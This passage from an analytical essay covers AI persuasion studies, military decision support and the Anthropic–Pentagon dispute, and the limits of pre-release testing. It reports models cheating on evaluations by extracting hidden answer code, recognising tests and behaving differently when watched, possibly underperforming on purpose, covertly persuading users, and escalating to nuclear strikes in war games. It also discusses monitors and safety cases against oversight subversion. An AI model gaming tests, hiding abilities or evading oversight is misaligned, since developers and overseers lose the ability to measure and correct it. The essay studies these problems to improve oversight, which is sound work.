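Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points after one with the pro-Trump chatbot. In Canada, the rises were 5 points for Mark Carney and 7 for Pierre Poilievre. The rise for Poilievre was only about 2.5 points when the chatbot had to avoid facts and evidence.

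These are large effects for politics. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. But the chatbots had the full attention of people who had agreed to take part, and the researchers recorded what people said they would do, not how they voted.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) comes closer to measuring behaviour. Participants talked to a model instructed to hide its aim, and could then sign real British petitions and donate money. A control group talked to a model about neutral topics such as recycling. The AI persuaded people to act, but its effect on their attitudes did not predict its effect on their behaviour. A test that measures only opinions could therefore overestimate or underestimate what a model can get people to do.

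### From one conversation to an election

To see what such an effect might mean for a whole electorate, suppose 10 million people vote, and a conversation with a campaign's chatbot makes 2% of them switch to its candidate, roughly the American result for Harris. Apart from the 2% and the rate of decay, the figures are invented.

| Assumption | Voters gained |
|---|---|
| Every voter has the conversation | 200,000 |
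| Only 5% of voters have it | 10,000 |
| A third of the effect lasts until election day | about 3,300 |
| The rival campaign wins back 60% of those voters | about 1,300 |

The final gain is about 0.01% of the electorate. That would change only a very close election.

How quickly the persuasive effect fades is uncertain. Lin and colleagues estimate that about a third of the change in candidate preference remained more than a month later, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect they measured remained after a month. But when Lin's team directly compared the people who had talked to each chatbot, the remaining difference in preference was not statistically significant. Fewer people had returned for the follow-up, so a small effect would have been hard to detect.

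Exposure is even less certain. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, demanding political conversations with a chatbot outside a survey. A pre-release test can't settle this, because it measures only the effect of conversations the testers arrange. In the example, a model twice as persuasive would gain the campaign about 2,600 voters instead of 1,300, whereas reaching half the electorate instead of 5% with the original model would gain it 13,000.

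### Hidden persuasion in everyday use

The owner of a popular assistant would already have an audience for covert persuasion, since people talk to the assistant every day. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested this danger with 3,160 people who used a chatbot for ordinary purposes. For eight weeks, some of them used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Their views shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how much opinions vary between people. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted the views of participants who had used the normal chatbot by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

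The everyday chatbot probably had less effect because it had to wait for a suitable opening, while the models in the petition experiment could talk about the petition throughout. Those models also hid their aim and still moved people to act, so hidden persuasion is not always weak.

The researchers conclude that a company would need to persuade users openly to have a meaningful effect, and that open persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to anger customers. That is reassuring about any one user, but less so about an assistant with a huge audience. If half of the 10 million voters used the same assistant, and its hidden persuasion worked a tenth as well as the campaign's chatbot, it would win 10,000 voters. That is far more than the campaign won, and no rival would respond because nobody would know. The estimate is probably too high for a presidential race, because the researchers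 chose basic income as a topic on which they expected people's views to be easier to change than most.

### What the policies say

OpenAI used to track persuasion as a danger before release. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), updated that April, tracked only three areas, none of them persuasion. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (which sets out how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

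Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized the new framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. Such tests would matter a good deal for persuasion, because extra training can make a model much more persuasive.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" in September 2025. Its current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April, still includes the threshold but calls it exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe additional harm could reasonably follow. The company assesses each new frontier model before its first external release. A model that reaches the threshold needs a safety case, and an internal body has to find the remaining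 risk acceptable.

To test for manipulation, Google DeepMind (2026) randomly assigns people to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, a model without such instructions, or a comparison group without AI, then measures their attitudes and behaviour. It assesses both how well manipulation works and how prone the model is to attempt it. The second measure is useful before release because a model that manipulates people without being asked has a fault its developer can fix.

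Providers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must always assess four risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. The others are cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown, providers have to keep reducing a risk until it is acceptable. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that they have to write scenarios of how each risk could arise in practice. For persuasion, a good scenario would have to state who uses the model, how many people they reach and who might respond to them. A score from a survey experiment leaves out these details.

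### Governing persuasion by use

A release threshold is the weakest tool available for governing AI persuasion. Companies can measure how persuasive a model is, but nobody knows what score should stop a release. A 15-point shift in opinion could come from a good explanation of vaccine safety or from a stream of false claims about a candidate. Withholding a frontier model would also achieve little if a campaign could train a small open-weight model to argue almost as well. Google DeepMind's framework recommends only moderate security for models that reach its threshold, because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society can defend itself.

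*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared four commercial models with videos of human advocates on immigration. The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while conversations with the models could last more than eight minutes, so the extra time could partly explain any advantage the models had over the videos.

Limits on use fit the evidence better, because they apply to the people who decide how many voters a model reaches and what it tells them. A government could require campaigns to tell voters when they are talking to an AI, and could ban companies from secretly instructing an assistant to favour a candidate. Vargiu and Nai suggest disclosure, limits on political outreach, and openness from developers about what they train their models to do. Such openness would show whether a company had trained a model to persuade.

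These rules would work even when a campaign runs an open-weight model on its own computers, because officials can fine the campaign even if they can't recall the model. They would be less effective against a foreign government that uses false accounts to hide its identity. Social media companies would have to find those accounts, and the model's developer might never learn of them.

Monitoring has to make up for some of these gaps, but opinion polls would not be enough. The eight-week experiment needed random assignment and thousands of people to detect its small effect, and a poll could not separate such a shift from the effects of other news. Auditors would learn more by examining the assistant itself. They could ask it the same political questions every week from accounts with different stated views, check its claims, and inspect its instructions and any reward model. They would need to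 do this well before an election.

Testing before release is still worth doing because it is inexpensive and gives auditors a baseline. If a new model were several times more persuasive than its predecessor, the developer could keep it out of political campaigns while researchers investigated why. Delaying the whole release would make sense only if the tests showed large changes in people's behavior in a setting where mistakes are hard to undo, and if no available model could already do the same.

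## Who can intervene when models inform military decisions?

A persuasive chatbot does harm by reaching many people, but a model that advises a military staff may have only a few users, who decide whom to attack. Military decision support is software that helps people make such decisions. A model can summarise intelligence reports, propose targets or compare courses of action, for example by estimating the losses from attacking tonight and from waiting a week. A person still decides, whereas an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has switched it on.

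The difference between a model informing a decision and making it shrinks when people are in a hurry. If an officer approves each proposed target after a few seconds, the model has largely chosen the targets, even though the officer made every final decision.

### The government as customer

Officials look out for danger when companies sell civilian models, but the officials who know most about the dangers of military models work for the customer, the Pentagon. The Pentagon decides how to use a model, keeps much of that use secret, and may want fewer limits than the developer does. Lawsuits are also a weak deterrent, because many of the people a mistake would harm are foreigners with little chance of winning in an American court.

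The developer also loses control once it delivers the model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes this loss of control for Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic makes for national security users. After Anthropic gives the model to the department or a contractor, the company cannot see what users ask, change the model or shut it down. Anthropic therefore has no more power to recall Claude Gov from those systems than it would have to recall an open-weight model, and only the government can withdraw it.

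### What the military uses models for

The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to an appeals court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. In 2026, the US military confirmed that it was using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict with Iran and said that humans made the final decisions, Fox News reported. The military's general AI platform, GenAI.mil, had almost 1.7 million users by July, according to Nextgov's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users* (2026), though many probably use it for office work.

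These statements show that military use is widespread, but not how often a model's advice was wrong or how often an officer rejected it. Outsiders need both figures to judge whether humans really made the decisions.

### Models in simulated crises

Most of the public evidence comes from war games. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, by having each play the leaders of eight fictional countries for 14 turns. The games began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. On each turn, the countries chose from 27 kinds of action, scored from -2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models escalated, often unpredictably, and some started arms races. A few games led to nuclear attacks. The most erratic model was a version of GPT-4 without the later training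 that makes a chatbot safe and helpful, so its results are weak evidence about the products a military would buy.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 games with more than 300 turns in total, choosing from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield. Larger strategic attacks were rare. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to back down, and no model chose to give in, even when losing badly.

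No humans played Payne's games, so it is hard to know how alarming this is. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared older models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario significantly affected their choices.

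Models can also give different advice about the same crisis. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) found meaningful inconsistencies in all five models they tested. Advice may vary with the language of the prompt as well. Payne ran his games only in English, and *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) investigates whether prompts in another language, such as Japanese, could make models more restrained. An ally's staff should therefore not rely on tests that Americans ran in English.

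These games differ from military staff work in ways that could make the models look more dangerous than they are. The models played leaders with full authority, whereas a real commander can ignore a model's advice. A game causes no real deaths, and a model may detect that it is in one. The researchers also chose the list of options, which included nuclear weapons.

But the war games also leave out the danger of mistakes in routine work, which makes up much of decision support. A model that never recommended a nuclear strike could still misjudge whether a building is a barracks or a school. The games are good evidence that nobody should assume a model will be cautious in a crisis, but they provide very little evidence about how many mistakes it would make in the day-to-day work of a war.

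### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Neither ban covered ordinary decision support, the most common military use of models, so the later dispute was not about that use.

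In autumn 2025, the Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not anticipate how much AI could reveal about Americans. He offered to help the department move to another supplier. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

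Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. He said that otherwise the department would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo. On 4 March, he emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the contract.

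The department had called Claude an unacceptable risk, but it gave itself 180 days to remove the model from its systems and was prepared to rely on it during active military operations in the meantime. The department had the power to withdraw the model but could not do so quickly, which is an example of the entrenchment Collingridge described.

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had acted under two laws, and disputes under the newer one go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

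| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, dating from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Actions under review | The designation, the president's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings | The exclusion of Claude from the department's supply chain |
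| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had violated the company's right to due process by giving it no notice or chance to respond. She held that section 3252 deals with covert acts such as hacking, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

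Lin's order also lists procedural violations. The law required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters to the committees mentioned none. Under the department's own rules, the under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Michael did it instead. The government's explanation also changed. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it lacked the access to do so, the government argued that the company could "poison" a future version. The government also conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on contractors doing other business with Anthropic.

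Lin did not order the department to use Claude, and she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his powers.

The majority in Washington read the 2018 law much more broadly. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao decided that a company can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, because what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". (CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court.) The judges found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

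Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress had been concerned about deception, and that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not that kind of risk.

The wording of the laws explains only part of the disagreement. The majority in Washington also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims, although Lin had accepted similar claims about the same events. The judges also differed over how far to trust the department on national security. The Washington panel had shown its view in April, when it refused to suspend the exclusion. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the department obtains AI during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

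On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) supports the request and objects that the panel relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress had explained which threats it meant. The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant it, because the court has reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Lin's ruling was still in effect after the September decision. For now, the department seems able to keep Claude out of its own supply chain under the 2018 law, but not to enforce the wider boycott.

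### The case for each side

The government's best argument is that military decisions should be made by a president, whom voters can remove, and not by the head of an AI company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

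The government also had a practical worry. Michael told the court that, in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An officer facing incoming missiles cannot wait for a company to respond. Although Anthropic can't alter a model it has delivered, it could train the next one to refuse some military requests. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a milder form of this problem in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it.

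Anthropic's best argument is that a lawful use can still be a bad one. The law may permit a commander to use an autonomous weapon that the model is too unreliable to control. The developer knows its model's weaknesses better than the customer does, as Shavell would expect, and a contract is one of the few ways the developer can act on that knowledge before delivery. Anthropic was also open about its terms, so the department could have bought from someone else.

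The unpredictability of AI supports arguments on both sides. At the May hearing, Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other AI models. If unpredictability makes Claude unsafe to rely on, it is a reason to test every supplier's model. Unpredictability also supports Anthropic's claim that such models should not yet control weapons.

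The government is right that a private company should not have the final say on lawful military operations. That justifies changing suppliers, which Anthropic had offered to help with, but not punishing the company for disagreeing. It also does not make any model more reliable. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" leaves the department to work out which uses are safe, so the department's own testing has to be good, and neither court had to decide whether that testing is good enough.

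### Testing the model and the staff

Cloud companies and the department already do some testing before a new version of Claude enters service. According to Lin's order, they give it tasks that resemble real ones and compare its answers with earlier results and with human answers. Anthropic does not supervise these tests. That independence is valuable, but the department is checking a product it wants to use, and the public does not see the results.

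Officers may also rely on the model's bad answers, so how they use it matters as well as how accurate it is. The department could test this with a trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran in biology, giving the same exercise to some staffs with the model and some without. The exercise would use past operations whose facts are now known. Testers would plant errors in the intelligence and count how many wrong targets each staff approved. They would repeat the exercise under time pressure, with different wording, and after every major model update.

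Invented figures show why the staff's behaviour matters as much as the model's accuracy:

| Targets proposed | Share that are wrong | Errors the officers catch | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 80% | 4 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 25% | 15 |
| 3,000 | 1% | 25% | 22 or 23 |

Officers have time to check each proposal in the first row but are rushed in the second. In the third, a new model makes half as many mistakes per target, so it would look better in a test of the model alone. But the staff uses its speed to consider three times as many targets, and more wrong targets get through than before.

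For a human to have real authority over an attack, the officer who approves it needs enough time, access to the original reports and the freedom to reject the model's advice without having to justify it. Commanders could also limit how many proposals one officer reviews in an hour. A record of each proposal and the officer's response would show whether officers ever disagree with the model. If an officer approves 500 proposals in a row, the model could be excellent, or the officer could have stopped checking.

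### Which military rules cover decision support?

Most government rules on military AI are written for weapons. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the military uses them. The directive also covers some weapons that suggest targets to a human operator, but it generally exempts them from this review. It does not cover a separate chatbot that helps staff draw up a target list, because the chatbot is not a weapon system.

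International law has a similar gap. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal. A state could review software that shapes its targeting as a method of warfare, but lawyers disagree about whether it has to. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews new weapons under its own policy.

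Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That would rule out handing the decision to a model, but a model could still advise the president.

The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. A general-purpose model that a company also sells to civilians must still meet the Act's civilian rules. European regulators may therefore learn something about a model that an army uses, but they have no power over how the army uses it.

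On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write the text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States proposed a slower path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The talks concern autonomous weapons, so the text will probably not cover decision support unless the drafters define human control in a way that covers the advice people receive. A requirement that a human approve every attack would not stop the rushed officers in the example from approving 15 wrong targets.

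### What Congress could do

Congress is better placed than a court or a foreign regulator to examine military decision support, because its committees can see classified evidence and it controls the Defense Department's budget. It can also act before anyone is harmed, while a court must wait for a lawsuit.

The dispute with Anthropic suggests that a duty to notify Congress is not enough. Hegseth sent identical letters to six committees that left out the legally required discussion of milder measures, and the committees did not ask for more information. Congress could refuse to fund a model's use in targeting until it receives specific evidence, such as the error rates of staffs with and without the model and the share of the model's proposals that officers rejected.

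Someone outside the programme should collect that evidence. The Pentagon has an independent office for operational testing that reports to Congress, but Hegseth cut its staff by about half in 2025. The office would need more people, including AI specialists, to test models as often as companies update them. In a war, the department may have to use a new model before testing is finished. In that case, it could let the model summarise reports but not propose targets, and show Congress the early test results within weeks.

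## What can testing before release establish?

Congress could refuse to fund a military model until it sees test results, and a company's board could require test results before a public launch. How much either should rely on the results depends on the testers' methods and on what the developer let them see.

### From a danger to a decision

A pre-release assessment starts with a threat model, a description of how harm could occur. It should be specific enough to test, such as "A gang with two competent programmers uses the model to break into hospitals that run unpatched software." Testers can then build a copy of a hospital network and see what the model adds to the programmers' skills. They can't do this with a description as vague as "The model could help hackers."

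The developer then sets a capability threshold. In the hospital example, the threshold might be that the model takes over the copied network by itself in at least one of ten attempts. The developer has to choose the number before seeing any results, since it could otherwise pick one that the model just misses. OpenAI's 2025 framework set two levels. The company would not deploy a model that reached the "High" level until safeguards had reduced the risk enough. A model that reached the "Critical" level would also need safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never planned to release it.

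Testers next try to draw out everything the model can do, which they call elicitation. A model may fail a task because it refuses, because it has no way to run code, or because the prompt was poor. A determined attacker could fix these problems, so testers need good tools, expert prompting and a version of the model without safeguards. Anthropic tested how well Claude Opus 5.5 could run a simulated covert influence campaign, using a "helpful-only" version with reduced safety training. According to Anthropic, this version was more capable than Claude Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. Testers also benefit from seeing the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, which often shows why it failed.

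Elicitation can prove that a model is able to do something, but proving that it can't is much harder. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved, and METR could not find a limit. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend.

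Once testers know what the model can do, they put the safeguards back and attack them. They need to test both the product as customers will get it, with its filters and account checks, and the monitoring behind it. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and had found several new weaknesses.

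The assessors then estimate the remaining risk. This depends on the company as well as the model, so they need incident records, security reviews and conversations with staff. For one review of an Anthropic risk report, METR read a draft of the company's internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

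Testers can estimate a risk, but they cannot settle whether the benefits of a release justify it. At present, the people who decide that usually work for the company that profits from the release. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a group of senior staff recommended safeguards, the company's leaders accepted or rejected the advice, and a board committee oversaw them.

| Step | What the assessors need | Rough time |
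|---|---|---|
| Describe the harm and set a threshold | Experts in the danger, but no model | Weeks, mostly reusable for the next model |
| Draw out the model's ability | A version without safeguards, raw reasoning and good tools | Two weeks for computer-based tests, months for a trial with people |
| Test the safeguards | The finished product and its monitoring | Three weeks |
| Estimate the remaining risk | Internal records and staff | A month |
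| Decide | The evidence and the power to delay | Days |

The times for the three middle steps come from exercises by METR and others, and the rest are guesses. Those three steps would take about nine weeks if done one after another, without a trial with human participants. Assessors could do some of the work in parallel, and they can describe the harms and set thresholds before the model exists.

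### How much time testers have had

METR has usually had much less than nine weeks. Before the release of Opus 5.5 in September, it had ten business days with the model and gave it five tasks. METR tested only whether the model would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic, and did not check whether the model complied with the company's thresholds. It called the evaluation preliminary.

METR had the same ten days with Mythos 5.1. It made its own judgment, but relied mainly on evidence supplied by Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

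Government testers can start earlier. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes ongoing testing by the American and British institutes during development. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has let outside testers examine early versions of its models since GPT-4. But an early version is still changing, as AISI found with Mythos Preview. A sensible compromise is to study an early version in depth, then repeat a short set of tests on the final one to look for differences.

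METR has also tried testing that doesn't depend on a release date, much like the regular checks that Helen Toner favours. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, it assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and no company had to hold back a product during the assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that each company gave it access to its most capable internal models.

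Readers outside an AI company often can't tell how good its tests were. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three model reports from spring 2025 with a standard for describing tests of chemical and biological capabilities. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test. Newer reports may be better, but if a company doesn't describe a test in enough detail, a low score could mean either a weak model or a weak test.

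### Two ways to be wrong

A test can clear a dangerous model or hold back a safe one. As an invented example, suppose 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and the test flags 9 of those 10 but also 9 of the 90 safe models.

| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 9 | 1 |
| Safe models | 9 | 81 |

The test is useful because only about 1% of the models it clears are dangerous, compared with 10% of all the models tested. But half of the models it flags are safe, so a flag alone justifies running a harder test rather than imposing a permanent ban.

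A lower threshold would catch more dangerous models but also hold back more safe ones. Developers and officials are likely to disagree about where to set it. Developers are biased toward a higher threshold because they lose money when a launch is late, while most of the harm from a dangerous model falls on other people. Officials have the opposite bias because voters blame them for disasters but rarely notice when a useful product is delayed.

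Safeguards involve the same choice on a smaller scale. With Opus 5.5, Anthropic temporarily chose a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it worked on reducing false alarms. Such caution has smaller drawbacks than delaying the model, and the company can reverse it in a day.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get forbidden help from a model, and its safeguards block every one. If the safeguards fail with probability p, the chance of 300 blocks in a row is (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives

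**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.**

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean result. The test does not distinguish a rate of zero from any rate up to about 1%.

That sounds reassuring until millions of people use the model. At a failure rate of 1%, a million attempts would produce 10,000 failures. The bound shrinks only in proportion to the number of trials, roughly as 3 divided by that number:

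| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures it allows in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

A computer can run 300,000 trials, but they would probably not be independent. If testers try 30 tricks and reword each one ten times, they have run 300 trials but may have learned little more than they would from 30, for which the upper bound is almost 10%.

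A more serious problem is that the calculation treats future attempts as random draws from the same pool as the tests, but attackers learn from each refusal, combine tricks that nearly worked, and share the ones that succeed. Someone who finds a reliable jailbreak can use it a thousand times, and the safeguards may fail every time.

On the other hand, most people who trigger a filter have neither the skill nor the wish to get past it, so the actual number of failures could be far below 10,000. The bound is neither a forecast nor a worst case. For deliberate attacks, the effort skilled people needed to get past the filter is a more useful measure. If four experts each needed 200 hours, officials can compare that with the effort a criminal gang or a foreign government would be willing to make.

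### Why results expire

A model's abilities can grow after release even if its weights don't change. Engineers write better software for running it, which lets it work longer, use more tools or check its own answers. Users find better prompts. If the developer offers fine-tuning or publishes the weights, people can also train the model further on a task it failed in testing.

By contrast, a new jailbreak gives attackers something closer to the version without safeguards, whose abilities the testers have already measured. Tests of that version therefore remain useful after the safeguards fail, whereas a finding that nobody could get past the safeguards stops being useful once someone does.

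In November 2025, METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement on earlier models, given no important changes to its design, its training incentives or what it could act on. METR estimated the model's "time horizon" at 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning that it would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person that long. By June 2026, METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours. The two figures are only roughly comparable, but the November judgment would have been badly out of date by then.

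Test results are sometimes old when they are published. METR wrote down its observations about Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them on 9 November. By then, it had completed another assessment with much more internal information, and it advised readers to consult that assessment for a broader understanding.

The tests also eventually stop being useful, because models come to solve every task. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

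### When models cheat or recognise a test

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how a measurement can break down even with good access. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

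| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. How the cheating should be counted also depends on the danger being assessed. It should count as failure in a test of whether the model can do honest research, but as relevant evidence in an assessment of whether the model could be used for hacking.

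A model that recognises a test is harder to evaluate, because it may behave well only while it thinks people are watching. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about its evaluation environment. Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, has shown in work with OpenAI that models behave differently when they know they are being evaluated and overseen.

In the earlier example with 100 models, suppose 8 of the 10 dangerous models recognise the test and behave well. The test would then catch about 2 dangerous models and clear 8, while still holding back 9 safe ones. About 9% of the cleared models would be dangerous, only slightly below the 10% before testing.

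A bad test result is still largely useful, because it reveals a problem the developer can fix. METR was somewhat reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating because the model misbehaved openly and OpenAI reported it, which suggested that the company would also notice worse behavior. METR would worry more if a future model showed far fewer faults, since it might have learned to hide them.

Models could also hide an ability by failing tests on purpose. To check for this, Anthropic had a Claude model examine 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6, including some from a helpful-only version. The company thought a model that hid its abilities would probably mention doing so somewhere in its reasoning. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* objects that this will probably stop being true when it matters most. The objection is fair, but the check could still catch a less careful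 model.

More realistic tests would help, but no artificial test is as realistic as ordinary work. The developer's staff use a new model for weeks or months before its release, and records of that use may show how the model behaves when nobody is testing it. Outside assessors have rarely seen those records.

### Safety cases

Engineers have long written safety cases for railways and nuclear plants. In a safety case, the developer states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each, so that a critic can look for the weakest part.

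OpenAI has begun writing safety cases for training, and a related project shows what such an argument could look like. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists four claims that Apollo Research will examine at OpenAI. Together they would support the conclusion that the company's models are not covertly working against it:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert oversight.
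- Strong tests do not draw out subversion.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Treating these as four separate layers of protection would be overconfident. If monitors cannot detect the reasoning, the records of internal use may show no sign of subversion even if a model has attempted it. If the models recognise tests, the second claim is also weak. Such connections are easier to see in a written argument than in a long list of test scores.

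The main weakness of a safety case is that the developer writes it and wants it to succeed, so it needs a reviewer who can see the evidence and is free to challenge the argument. A safety case also covers only the use it describes. An argument that a model is safe for a hospital's billing department to use, with every action logged, would not justify publishing the model's weights.

### Assessors inside the companies

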